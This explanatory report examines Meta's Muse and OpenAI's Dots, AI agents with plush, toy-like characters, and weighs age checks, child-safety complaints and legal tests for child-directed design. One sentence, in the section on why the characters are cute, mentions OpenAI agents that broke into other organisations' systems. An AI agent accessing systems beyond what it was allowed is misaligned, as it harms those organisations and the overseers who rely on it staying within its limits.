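Muse and Dots are assistants that can send emails, book appointments and help users spend money, and both have characters that look like toys. Meta and OpenAI launched them three weeks apart in September 2026 and limited the personal versions to adults. The companies designed the characters themselves, so they can't blame users for the basic look, as Character.AI could for its cartoon puppies.

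### What the two companies launched

Meta introduced Muse on September 8. People talk to it in a window like a text-message thread, while the agent works on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud, according to Axios. It can search for products and go through an online checkout, but the user has to approve the total before paying, Sataua reported.

Jolly came later that month. It is fuzzy with rosy cheeks, and writers disagree about what it is. Ifeng's *AI越来越让人害怕，科技公司为什么突然集体开始“卖萌”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, described it as egg-shaped. The A.V. Club's *We're aware of Meta's push to sex-meme its AI mascot* suggested a cross between a baked bean and an Ewok, a small furry creature from *Star Wars*. Dellinger, who had compared it to a Labubu doll, also called it a yeti.

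Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a device called Muse Charm at the company's Connect conference in September. Hahn (2026) wrote in *Meta debuts Tamagotchi-style "charm" housing an AI agent* that it looks like an Apple Watch with a small lanyard instead of a strap. The device will house the owner's version of Jolly. Dellinger expected people to play with it like a Tamagotchi, the handheld virtual pet that became a craze in the 1990s. As of mid-November, the Charm had not been released.

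OpenAI unveiled Dots on September 29. A Dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations and can use the apps its owner connects, as Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) explains. At the launch, OpenAI showed pink, blue, green, yellow and purple characters with names such as Iggy, Jojo and Alfred. Some wear berets, bow ties or glasses. Users can change a character's name and look, or go without one.

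The description attached to the main image of OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls the characters "colorful plush dot characters", and the one for *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* calls them "fuzzy". These descriptions would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the characters look nothing like soft toys.

Elon Musk's xAI had already given its chatbot Grok two animated companions in 2025, a flirtatious anime-style woman called Ani and a cartoon red panda called Rudi. A rule about cartoon animals would have covered Rudi but not Ani, whose flirting was the more obvious danger to a teenager.

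### How the age limits work

Meta brands Muse as a productivity assistant for people aged 18 and over, according to TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* (November 2026). The technology site tbreak reported that Meta asks even users who start on the free version for a payment card, because their usage can move them onto a paid plan.

The card requirement probably keeps out many young children. It is less of an obstacle to a fifteen-year-old with a debit card, which is why Ofcom does not accept debit card payments as a strict age check. It also doesn't stop a nine-year-old from using Muse on a tablet where her father has already set it up. The age limit would be much more convincing if Meta also estimated users' ages from their behaviour or checked their ID.

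OpenAI restricts access to Dots in more ways. *Getting started with your dot* limits them to users aged 18 and over on the personal Plus and Pro plans. Plus costs $20 a month and Pro starts at $100. The free plan and the cheaper Go plan don't include a Dot. In business, education and healthcare workspaces, access depends on separate eligibility rules and on the administrator.

Paying for ChatGPT does not prove that someone is an adult, though, because under-18s can also have paid personal plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*. ChatGPT moves an account to its teen version if the age the user gave, a verified age or OpenAI's prediction indicates that the user is under 18. Adults whom OpenAI has misjudged can verify their age through an outside company, Persona. OpenAI presumably uses the same age category to decide who may have a Dot.

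If so, the weak point is a child who gives a false birth date and uses ChatGPT much as an adult would. Shared accounts are another problem, because OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once Persona has confirmed that the holder is an adult. Age prediction would therefore not detect a daughter who later starts using her mother's Dot.

### Why the characters are cute

Sataua reported that OpenAI gave *Fortune* fairly practical reasons for the design. Its designers worked with outside partners and took some inspiration from Codex Pets, an earlier feature of its coding tool. They wanted something approachable that would not get in the way of work. They tried abstract shapes, recognisable objects and various textures before settling on a set of shapes, colours and accessories that users could combine. Different names and faces help people tell agents apart when several share a workspace,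 and the animation shows when an agent is busy.

These reasons are believable and have nothing to do with children. Someone running four agents will more easily remember that Alfred is handling the invoices than that agent 3 is. But users could also tell the agents apart by numbers in four different colours, so the workspace argument does not explain why the characters look plush.

Meta did not answer *Fortune*'s questions about Jolly's design, so outsiders have to judge Meta's purpose from its advertising and from the character itself. Meta's silence is not evidence that the company wants to reach children, since companies often ignore reporters' questions.

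According to Ifeng, the brand consultant Allen Adamson had a simpler explanation for both companies' choices, which was that people increasingly fear AI but find it hard to fear something cute. The same article cited an online survey of 1,300 consumers in which more than half agreed that AI threatens society's existence and nearly 70% worried about jobs. *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid of Its AI* (Wright, 2026) connects the Dots characters to OpenAI's recent trouble with agents that broke into other organisations' systems.

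Trust is also a commercial problem for companies that make shopping agents. In a *Vogue Business* survey quoted by Sataua, 72% of respondents said they would not share their card details, and only 31% would leave their shopping to an AI agent even if it understood their taste. These companies therefore have good reason to give their agents a friendly character, even if no child ever sees it.

The *Wall Street Journal*'s own comparison is a little awkward for this defence. In a passage quoted by Lee (2026), in *Tech Companies Roll Out Cuddly Mascots to Ease AI Anxiety*, the newspaper asked whether a sweet triangle could win over AI sceptics as the Jolly Green Giant got children to eat vegetables. The techniques that reassure nervous adults may well be the ones advertisers developed for children. Cheryl Berman, who told the newspaper that a successful character turns an abstract technology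 into a friend people recognise, had worked on advertisements with Ronald McDonald and Tony the Tiger.

Companies can also sell assistants without making them cute. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said the new Siri was "not designed to be your friend", according to bdnews24.com's *Cute AI mascots* (2026), and Apple gave it a plainer, greyer look. A regulator could cite Siri as evidence that an assistant can work without a furry mascot. Meta could answer that it is entitled to a different style.

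### Whom the marketing addresses

Most of the visible marketing for Muse is about things adults do. Jolly appears on billboards in New York and San Francisco and in television advertisements. Online, it wears a sports headband as a fitness helper and headphones while it helps someone shop. At the Connect conference, a life-size Jolly danced with attendees.

Some of the promotion is clearly adult. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a series of sexual jokes about Jolly on X. One picture parodies the film *Challengers* by showing Jolly in bed with two men. The A.V. Club treated the posts as an apparent attempt to promote Muse. Spotify and GitHub then used much tamer versions of Jolly to announce that their services worked with it.

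The posts are good evidence that the company didn't intend to reach young children, since it would be strange to court eight-year-olds this way. They are much weaker evidence about teenagers, who may enjoy a rude joke about a furry mascot. The distinction matters because COPPA protects children under 13, while the British rules cover everyone under 18.

Children are more likely to see billboards and television advertisements than jokes on an executive's account. A child who passes a picture of Jolly on her way to school can't tell that the product is for adults unless the advertisement makes this clear. She may not be able to open an account, but she can learn to like the character and ask for it.

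Meta called Muse the first personal AI agent "Built for Everyone" in the headline of *Introducing Muse* (2026). A critic could cite this as a statement to consumers about the intended audience, which the FTC may consider under COPPA. It is weak evidence because the phrase most naturally refers to people without technical skills.

Critics can find even less evidence in OpenAI's marketing that Dots are aimed at children. The company's examples of what a Dot can do are mostly tasks for adults, such as noticing a higher internet bill, looking for an apartment, rearranging volunteers' shifts and finding customers for a small business. But OpenAI expects the characters to appear in its advertising, so the point about billboards could soon apply to Dots too.

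Another Meta product, Waddle World, looks much more like something for children. Released in October 2026, it is a game in which users hatch and raise a virtual pet that remembers what they tell it and makes things based on their interests. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids* that the game was available only in the Philippines and collected data including location and contact information.

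Hutchinson describes Waddle World as "aimed at kids", but the passage he quotes from Meta's app listing doesn't mention children. It describes a cosy pet-care game and a modern take on the Tamagotchi, which could equally be aimed at adults who once owned one. Still, the game consists entirely of looking after a pet, whereas Jolly is the face of a tool for errands. A COPPA case about Waddle World could therefore rely on what users do as well as on how the pet looks.

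### Objections from child-safety campaigners

Sataua noted that on September 30, the day after OpenAI introduced Dots, Fairplay issued a statement on Meta's and OpenAI's use of children's mascots for AI agents. Fairplay's *Disney betrays kids with OpenAI deal, child advocacy group says* (2025) had made a similar complaint about the Disney characters in Sora.

The complaint was easier to make about Sora because Mickey Mouse had generations of child fans before OpenAI licensed him. Jolly had existed for only weeks when Fairplay spoke out, and critics of a new character have to argue from its resemblance to things children already like. Jolly looks like a Labubu doll, but that only partly supports their case, because adults buy collectible toys too.

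TechRadar reported in November that AI experts and children's safety campaigners saw severe risks to children and teenagers in Muse and the planned Charm. They were concerned about combining a cuddly design with always-on microphones and recording of the user's surroundings.

Even a plain grey box on a kitchen table would record a child's conversation, whether or not she touched it, so a duty to protect people who happen to be in the room should apply to every such device. Jolly's toy-like look adds the separate risk that a child will pick it up, talk to it and tell it secrets. A duty based on Jolly's face would have to rest on the evidence that children want to play with it.

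The Charm considerably strengthens the campaigners' case, because a child can play with a small creature on a lanyard even if she has little use for an agent that compares television prices. Dellinger, a critic of Meta, thought Muse itself was mainly for people with spare money, because so much of what it does is buying things. He called the Charm's design kid-friendly but still expected many adults to adopt it.

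The Charm is also a physical object, so it might fall under California's ban on toys with companion chatbots for under-16s. The A.V. Club describes it as a way to carry around a "companion-slash-personal-assistant". Labeling it adults-only would help Meta argue that the ban doesn't apply, but selling it alongside Tamagotchis would weaken that argument.

### What research on cuteness can settle

Meta and OpenAI could cite research on trust. A 2024 study in the journal *Research in Interactive Marketing* found that people become more attached to AI agents with a baby-like, whimsical appearance and see them as more trustworthy, according to bdnews24.com. The study encouraged marketers to use cuteness in their AI brands. The news article doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, so a regulator can't tell from it how strongly cuteness influences people.

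That finding gives companies an obvious reason to choose cute characters for adult customers, which weakens any argument that a cute mascot must be meant for children. But if a baby-like face makes adults trust a product more than it deserves, a similar effect on children would be more worrying, because they have less experience to correct for it. A study of consumers in general cannot show whether the effect on children is larger, smaller or absent.

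Tom Roberts, a researcher at the University of Exeter, found that people tend to relate to AI agents as they would to fictional characters. He warned that such characters may persuade people of things that are "false, unjustified, or unethical". This danger comes from what the agent says, so a cute design makes it worse only if users believe a cute agent more readily.

The 2026 review of studies on chatbots found that humanlike personas, voices and fantasy characters encourage children to treat software as a person. Jolly fits that description reasonably well, particularly now that Meta has a model for live video conversation with customisable voices, as tbreak reported. A child who talked to Muse might well treat it as a friend, but this finding doesn't show whether many children would want to talk to it.

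There is also some evidence that adults like toy-like characters. Clawd, an orange pixel crab that an Anthropic employee made in 2024, became popular with software developers and later became the mascot of the company's coding tool. Anthropic gives away Clawd merchandise at developer events but does not use the crab in consumer marketing. One seller on the craft marketplace Etsy priced an unofficial plush Clawd, about 24 centimetres tall, at $148.23. The seller probably did not expect children to buy it with their own money, though the listing does not prove that anyone paid that price.

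None of this measures how many children use Muse or Dots. The cuteness study came out two years before either product, and the experiment with Fluffo, the storytelling red panda, used a character researchers had built for young children. The most useful figures would come from the companies. Meta could count the accounts it has removed or suspects of belonging to minors, and OpenAI could count the under-18 accounts that tried to open a Dot. The FTC demanded user numbers by age from both companies in its 2025 study of AI companions, and a similar order could cover these products.

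To find out whom Jolly attracts, a researcher could show children and adults its picture alongside a plain logo and a few established children's characters, ask each person which product they want to try, and compare the two groups' answers. Asking about preference would avoid a weakness of the study by Fischer and colleagues, which measured only whether children recognised Joe Camel.

### Five tests applied to Jolly

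The tobacco and gambling tests do not legally apply to Muse, but applying them shows how much the answer depends on the question a regulator asks. The table assesses Jolly as Meta has presented it so far, without the Charm.

| Test | Facts that count | Missing evidence | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco settlement's definition of a cartoon | A fuzzy creature with a human-like face that dances, exercises and shops | None that matters, since the definition ignores children | Jolly is a cartoon |
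| COPPA's "directed to children" | Toy-like animated character, but adult tasks, an 18+ limit, a payment card and sexual jokes in promotion | Meta's marketing plans; the share of users under 13 | Not directed to children |
| Particular appeal | Looks like a toy, but adults have visibly taken to it | A survey comparing under-18s with adults | Unproven, and probably not met |
| Strong appeal | Cute, fuzzy and similar to a soft toy; on billboards and television | How much under-18s actually like Jolly | Met |
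| Likely to be accessed by children | Popular general assistant with a toy-like character, but a payment card and an 18+ limit | Number of child users; any further age checks | Probably met in California; in Britain, probably met unless Meta adds strict checks |

The tobacco definition is the easiest to apply. Jolly is a cartoon under it whether people see an egg, a yeti or a bean, because the settlement covers human characteristics given to animals, plants or objects, and anything that uses a similar technique. A Dot in glasses and a bow tie would also be a cartoon, but a Dot without a character would not, nor would a plain coloured shape that had no face and did nothing unnatural.

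The result under COPPA is the opposite because Jolly's appearance is only one factor. The Genshin Impact complaint, the closest precedent, cited both a childlike mascot and payments to video makers whom children follow. Nothing comparable has come to light in Muse's marketing, and FTC staff doubt in their guide that subjects such as finance and employment attract children. The result could quickly change if Meta paid a popular Minecraft streamer to show off Jolly or mentioned ten-year-olds in its plans.

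The FTC may also look at the ages of people who use similar services, and Meta has complicated its own case on that factor. Muse looks like a product for adults when compared with other shopping agents, but the Charm in particular might not when compared with Waddle World. OpenAI also has a pet-themed feature, Codex Pets, but it belongs to a coding tool, so it is much weaker evidence of a young audience. OpenAI sells Dots largely as a way to get work done, which makes them even less likely than Muse to count as directed to children.

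Nobody can settle whether these characters have particular appeal to children without data from both children and adults. The memes, the conference dancing and Muse's weeks near the top of Apple's App Store suggest a substantial adult following, but they are poor measures of it because people may download a capable assistant without caring about its mascot. The answer could vary among the Dots characters, and the more abstract ones would probably appeal no more to children than to adults.

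Jolly would have the most trouble with the strong-appeal test, because the British guidance warns particularly against characters that resemble soft toys. If a casino put Jolly on a billboard, it could not expect to win by arguing that the product was for adults, since that argument failed for Mr Vegas's pink elephant.

Some of the Dots characters would probably pass this test and others fail. A fuzzy purple figure in a beret would be at serious risk of failing, especially as OpenAI uses the word "plush". A smooth blue shape with no face might pass, since the regulator accepted Sweet Bonanza's bright, bubbly lettering. An advertiser that used Dots would have to choose its characters one by one.

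Likely access is the only one of the five tests whose result depends heavily on the country. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading of California's design code, Jolly's cartoon look alone could be enough to meet the test. Meta could reply that nobody should expect children to use an adults-only shopping agent, but that argument would be less persuasive for a general assistant that anyone with a card and a phone can try than for tax software.

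Britain's test starts with whether children can access a service. It would matter if Muse launched there, but Meta has so far released Muse only in North America, Japan and Singapore, with India to follow. An 18+ label and a card would not meet Ofcom's standard for keeping children out, so Meta would need good evidence that few children used Muse and that it was not the kind of service to attract many. Jolly would make the second point harder to argue, though a broadly useful assistant might attract many children whatever its mascot.

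The British question now applies to Dots, which OpenAI extended to the UK on December 2, 2026. ChatGPT plainly has child users, since it has a version for teenagers, so OpenAI would have to argue that Dots are a separate part that children cannot reach. Its age sorting is a better start than requiring a payment card, but Ofcom expects a company to keep out everyone whom its checks have not identified as an adult. OpenAI says ChatGPT applies the teen version when something indicates that a user is under 18, so a child who gives no such indication could be treated as an adult.

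OpenAI could fix this without making the characters less plush by asking every Dots user to pass a Persona check, if that check is accurate enough. Meta could do the same for Muse, but children would still see Jolly on its billboards.

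## Intent, audience and design compared as grounds for liability

Jolly is plainly a cartoon under the tobacco settlement but probably not directed to children under COPPA, because the two tests rest on different grounds for liability. Developer intent, audience composition and character design each work well for some products and badly for others. Companies also adapt to whichever ground the law uses, sometimes in ways that leave children worse off.

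### Developer intent

Intent fits ordinary ideas of blame better than audience or design does. Suppose two companies each discover that a thousand ten-year-olds are using their adults-only assistants. One paid a children's entertainer to recommend its product, while the other advertised only in accountancy magazines. Most people would want to treat the first company more harshly, as an intent test does. Such a test also protects the tax company that drew its duckling to calm nervous adults.

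Proof of intent can be very strong when it exists. Epic's internal message about themes relevant to 8- to 14-year-olds was much stronger evidence than Fortnite's flying school bus. But the message came from Epic's own records, and any company that has read the complaint can tell its staff not to write such things down. It can also hold the same meeting without minutes, or describe its target market without mentioning age.

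An intent test also misses children whom companies didn't mean to attract. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 found that 36% of nine-year-olds had used one. This doesn't show that any company wanted nine-year-olds as customers, so if liability depended only on intent, a company could keep serving them without any duty to protect them.

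Supporters of an intent test can answer that courts infer intent from conduct, as California courts did when they looked at the magazines in which R.J. Reynolds advertised. Courts can use the same reasoning against any company that learns it has child users and changes nothing. But the more a court relies on who used the product, the closer it comes to applying an audience test, and legislators might do better to write that test explicitly into law.

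### Audience composition

A law based on audience protects children whichever services they use. Eight in ten British children use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom figures reported in Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. Of those children, 35% use them daily and more than half use them for homework or hobbies. About 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had turned to a chatbot for company or someone to talk to.

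Most of these children probably didn't start using AI because of a character. In the American survey, only 15% of the 9- to 12-year-olds and 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot". No other kind of screen media in the survey had such a wide gap between use and enjoyment. One explanation the Youth AI Safety Institute offers is that children treat a chatbot as a tool, like a search engine. If so, a regulator who looked for lovable characters would overlook the products that children use most.

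An audience test can be applied only after a product has launched and has user figures. A regulator may not see those figures until many children have already had the conversations the law was meant to prevent. The test also gives companies a reason not to ask users' ages, since the answers could become evidence against them.

Legislators have partly remedied the second problem. Under California's SB 1119 and Britain's Online Safety Act, a company that never checks whether children use its product must act as if they do, so it gains little by not checking. Neither law makes user figures for a new product available any sooner.

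### Share or headcount

A law based on the audience usually needs a threshold, which can be the share of users who are children or the number of children. Suppose a general assistant with a plain text box has 100 million users, of whom 2% are children, and a riddle app with a cartoon otter has 50,000 users, of whom 60% are children.

For the thresholds, take the 15% limit on teenage readers from the R.J. Reynolds settlement and the 100,000 young followers from CAP's gambling guidance.

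| | General assistant | Otter riddle app |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 50,000 |
| Share who are children | 2% | 60% |
| Number of children | 2 million | 30,000 |
| Does a 15% threshold cover it? | No | Yes |
| Does a threshold of 100,000 children cover it? | Yes | No |

The share threshold leaves out two million children, about 67 times the number who use the otter app, while the headcount threshold excludes an app whose typical user is a child.

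Lowering the thresholds would cover too many other services. The share would have to fall to 2% to cover the assistant, which would also cover a birdwatching forum with one child among its 50 members. The headcount would have to fall to 30,000 to cover the otter app, which a service with 100 million users would reach if only 0.03% of them were children.

A better rule would cover any service that meets either threshold. Ofcom already accepts either kind of evidence. The duties should then vary with the proportion of users who are children. If most users are children, the company can reasonably redesign the whole product for them, because few adults would lose anything. If a service has two million children among 98 million adults, the company should build separate settings for the children and leave the adults' version alone.

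### What chatbot companies can know about age

Both thresholds depend on knowing how many users are children. Chatbot companies have an unusual source of evidence for this, because users mention school, birthdays and favourite television programmes as they talk. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity could estimate a child's age from a conversation, and whether they then acted on the estimate. All five had policies against use by under-13s, although Google made an exception for Gemini accounts supervised by a parent.

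The researchers wrote messages for imaginary users aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match each age, and a script typed them into the chatbots' websites without logging in. Some messages gave the user's age, birth date or school grade. Others only hinted at the user's age, for instance by asking for help with sums from their school year or for programmes similar to *Phineas and Ferb*.

After each of these messages, the script prompted the chatbot to guess the user's age. Every conversation ended with a request for a short poem about dogs, to check whether the chatbot would still reply. The researchers ran 1,050 conversations between December 2025 and January 2026, including some with imaginary teenagers and adults for comparison.

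| What the imaginary child had revealed | Guesses that correctly put the child under 13 |
|---|---|
| One hint | 19% |
| Six hints in the same conversation | 42% |
| One direct statement of age | 93% |
| Direct statements after six hints | 99% |

The chatbots recognized younger children much more often than older ones, which the averages don't show. After six hints, they classified the five-year-old as under 13 in 10 of 15 conversations, but the eleven-year-old in only 1 of 15. Many small children probably reveal their age through their spelling. Eleven-year-olds are harder to detect and also more likely to be users, since 55% of them had used AI in the American survey.

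The chatbots did almost nothing in response to what they had inferred about the user's age. They didn't block the user in any of the 720 conversations with imaginary children, even after the user stated their age directly. In two conversations, a chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult, but neither reply mentioned parental consent.

The researchers then built their own version by instructing Google's Gemini 3 model to track the user's likely age and end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It ended 59 of 60 conversations in which the child had directly stated their age once. The technical obstacle is therefore small, at least for children who say how old they are.

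Figueira and colleagues also suspect the chatbots of "willful ignorance". The chatbots guessed a user's age more readily when the user seemed to be a teenager or an adult, and some wrote in a childish style while maintaining that the user was older. This part of the argument is weaker because, in one conversation, ChatGPT calculated that a user born in 2020 would be 16 in 2026, which looks more like bad arithmetic than a policy. The pattern would still justify asking the companies how they train their models to respond to questions about age.

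The paper argues that a child who reveals her age in a chat gives the company actual knowledge under COPPA. The FTC guidance it quotes is less definite. Under that guidance, a company may have such knowledge if a child announces her age "under certain circumstances". A company could object that no employee read the message.

The researchers sensibly ask regulators to clarify the term, and note that some state laws already treat wilful disregard of a user's age as knowledge. That approach would suit chatbots well, because a company's software can easily check for phrases like "i am 9 years old" in messages it already processes.

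The experiments don't show how the companies treat people with accounts. OpenAI announced age prediction for its consumer plans in *Our approach to age prediction* on January 20, 2026, when the study was nearly over. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. Months of account history could well reveal more than six hints, but OpenAI concedes that the prediction "is not perfect".

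### What age checks cost

OpenAI's system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Sherwood News. At that rate, 240,000 of the two million children using the hypothetical assistant would get the adult version.

Suppose the system also mistakes 5% of adults for children (another invented figure). It would then flag 1.76 million children and 4.9 million adults, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to adults. If the company counted every flagged account as a child's, it would report a child audience of 6.7% instead of 2%. On the otter app, the same error rates would produce 26,400 correct flags and only 1,000 wrong ones.

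Age prediction is a poor way to measure the audience of a product used mostly by adults, and the makers of those products are the most likely to dispute that they have many child users. A regulator would need to correct for its error rates before comparing the result with a threshold.

Mistakes in age detection also reduce adults' privacy. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in ChatGPT's teen mode. To leave it, they may have to send Persona a live selfie or an identity document. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. These limits are reasonable, but an adult who has been asking a chatbot about a divorce or an illness may still dislike having to show a passport to continue.

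Estimating age from a face can avoid the need for a document, but it has its own drawbacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software. Its "Challenge 25" test resembles a shop's policy of asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. NIST defines a false positive as a person below the age limit whose estimated age is above the threshold.

The best algorithm had a false positive rate of about 1.7% in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The wide margin keeps most children out, but a 22-year-old has to provide further proof even if the software guesses her age exactly. Errors are larger for some demographic groups than for others, so the software may challenge some adults more often than others of the same age.

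Children can also get round checks, although few admit to it. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reports that 51% of British 8- to 17-year-olds on popular services said a service had asked them to prove their age after the Online Safety Act's duties to children came into force, up from 41% before. Only 5% said they had bypassed a check, while 16% thought they could. Some children may not have wanted to tell a researcher. About half had apparently never faced a check, which is a larger gap than the reported bypassing.

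The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* argues that AI chatbots urgently need age verification that works at a large scale. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation is critical of such checks. Whether to require them depends on what a child could encounter without them. It is reasonable to require a selfie for access to sexual role-play, but hard to justify requiring one for a harmless riddle.

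### Character design

A regulator can judge a character's design before any child has used the product. Users don't have to prove their age, and the company can't keep the design secret because customers have to see it. The company also benefits, because it can change a risky mascot before printing the packaging. Audience figures and internal emails don't allow such early assessment as reliably.

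A rule about cute characters could cover products made for adults, since adults buy Labubu dolls and many software developers are fond of Clawd, the pixel crab. It could also miss a plain text chatbot with two million child users. In the United States, the rule could face a free-speech challenge if a character's appearance alone triggered the duties.

Defenders of design rules can reply that a false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a question. A shop assistant who asks a young-looking adult for ID isn't making an accusation, and the customer can still buy the wine. This reply addresses the concerns of the owner of a toy-like mascot with few child users, but it doesn't help children who use a plain text box, which wouldn't trigger the rules.

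### Meta's settlement with the states

Facebook and Instagram show that a company can end up with extensive duties to children without using a childlike character. The states suing Meta alleged that it had built features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers and had misled the public about the risks, according to the California Attorney General's Office. The federal trial began on August 18, 2026. It also included claims by 29 states that Meta had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026).

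The two sides settled within days. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment on August 26, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). By default, teenagers will be limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m. and no push notifications during school hours. Meta must also hide like counts by default.

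Meta must identify under-13s and teenagers "with a high level of accuracy" within a year, without requiring government ID, according to *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. Under-13s may not use either app.

These protections depend on the user's age, so Meta could not avoid them by changing its logo or colours. However, the settlement doesn't establish a general legal test, because Meta agreed to its terms, much as R.J. Reynolds had agreed to the cartoon ban, and no court decided whether the states had proved their case.

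A settlement also doesn't bind competitors, though a statute could, and they may attract the teenagers whom Meta has locked out for the night. The states tried to address this with a financial arrangement under which Meta will withhold about $5.3 billion until YouTube and TikTok adopt some of the same changes and each contribute a similar sum (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*).

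The time limits apply only to Facebook and Instagram, but the age-assurance requirement might eventually affect Muse. Once Meta can sort Instagram users by age with high accuracy, it will struggle to argue that doing the same for an assistant with a fuzzy mascot is impractical.

### Four rules for a childlike character

Legislators could give character design different degrees of legal force. The table applies four possible rules to the invented assistant, the otter app and the tax software with the duckling, assuming that no children use the tax software.

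| Rule | Plain assistant, 2 million children | Otter app, 30,000 children | Duckling tax software, no children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design alone triggers full duties | No duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| Design triggers only an audience assessment | No duties | Assessment, then full duties | Assessment only |
| Design creates a presumption that effective age assurance can rebut | No duties | Full duties unless it keeps children out | Full duties unless it checks ages |
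| Design is evidence of intent only | No duties without other proof of intent | Depends on its plans and marketing | Probably no duties |

Almost all children who use chatbots use plain assistants, which none of these rules reliably covers. A legislature could therefore use a design rule only as a supplement to a rule based on the audience or on what a chatbot does in conversation.

California's design code, as the Ninth Circuit reads it, comes closest to imposing full duties based on design alone, because features such as cartoons can be enough for the law to apply. Under a rule based only on design, a company could not avoid its duties by staying ignorant of its users' ages. But the tax company would owe these duties even though it has no child users.

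A rule based on a character's appearance would also be easy to evade. The riddle company could replace its otter with a glowing circle and keep the giggle, the puns and the affection. If the law also covered voice and manner, judges would have to decide which jokes were childish. They have already disagreed about whether a photograph of a tractor was part of a cartoon.

**Audience assessment.** Ofcom similarly requires companies to reassess their audience before a significant design change, although British companies must do the first assessment whatever their products look like. If design alone triggered the assessment, the tax company, if covered by mistake, would have to spend some time on it and perhaps run a survey. The survey could estimate the share of children from a sample, so the company would not have to verify every customer's age.

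A company would still want the assessment to find few children, since a high number would bring further duties, and it might choose a method that undercounts them. A legislature could reduce this problem by specifying acceptable methods and by presuming that children use the product if the company has no reliable evidence. The company would then have a reason to do the research properly.

Under a **rebuttable presumption**, an AI product with a plush mascot would be presumed to have child users until its maker showed that strict age checks kept them out. British gambling advertisers already have a similar option, since they may show ads with a cuddly elephant to verified adults. Of the four rules, this one most directly rewards a company for learning its users' ages.

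This would reduce adults' privacy. Every customer of the tax company might have to take a selfie to prove their age because the company's character is a duckling, even if no child had ever opened the software. Legislators could avoid that by letting a company also use good audience evidence to rebut the presumption.

They would also have to decide how accurate "effective" age assurance must be. If two million children tried to use an assistant with a plush mascot and the age checks missed 12% of them, the company could admit 240,000 children and still avoid its duties to them. The presumption should therefore apply again if a company learns that many children are getting past the checks.

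Under an intent-only rule, a character's design would matter only as evidence of whom the company meant to attract. A company with innocent reasons for its mascot would therefore face little risk of liability. Cognosphere's defence of Genshin Impact similarly stressed whom the company had designed the game for. COPPA gives design more weight, because a cartoon can count towards finding that a service is directed to children, whatever its maker intended.

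A company with worse reasons could protect itself by writing only about adult customers in its records and holding its other discussions in person. It would also have a strong incentive not to learn its users' ages, and its lawyers might advise it not to, because keeping the otter would start to look deliberate once the company knew that, say, a third of its users were ten years old.
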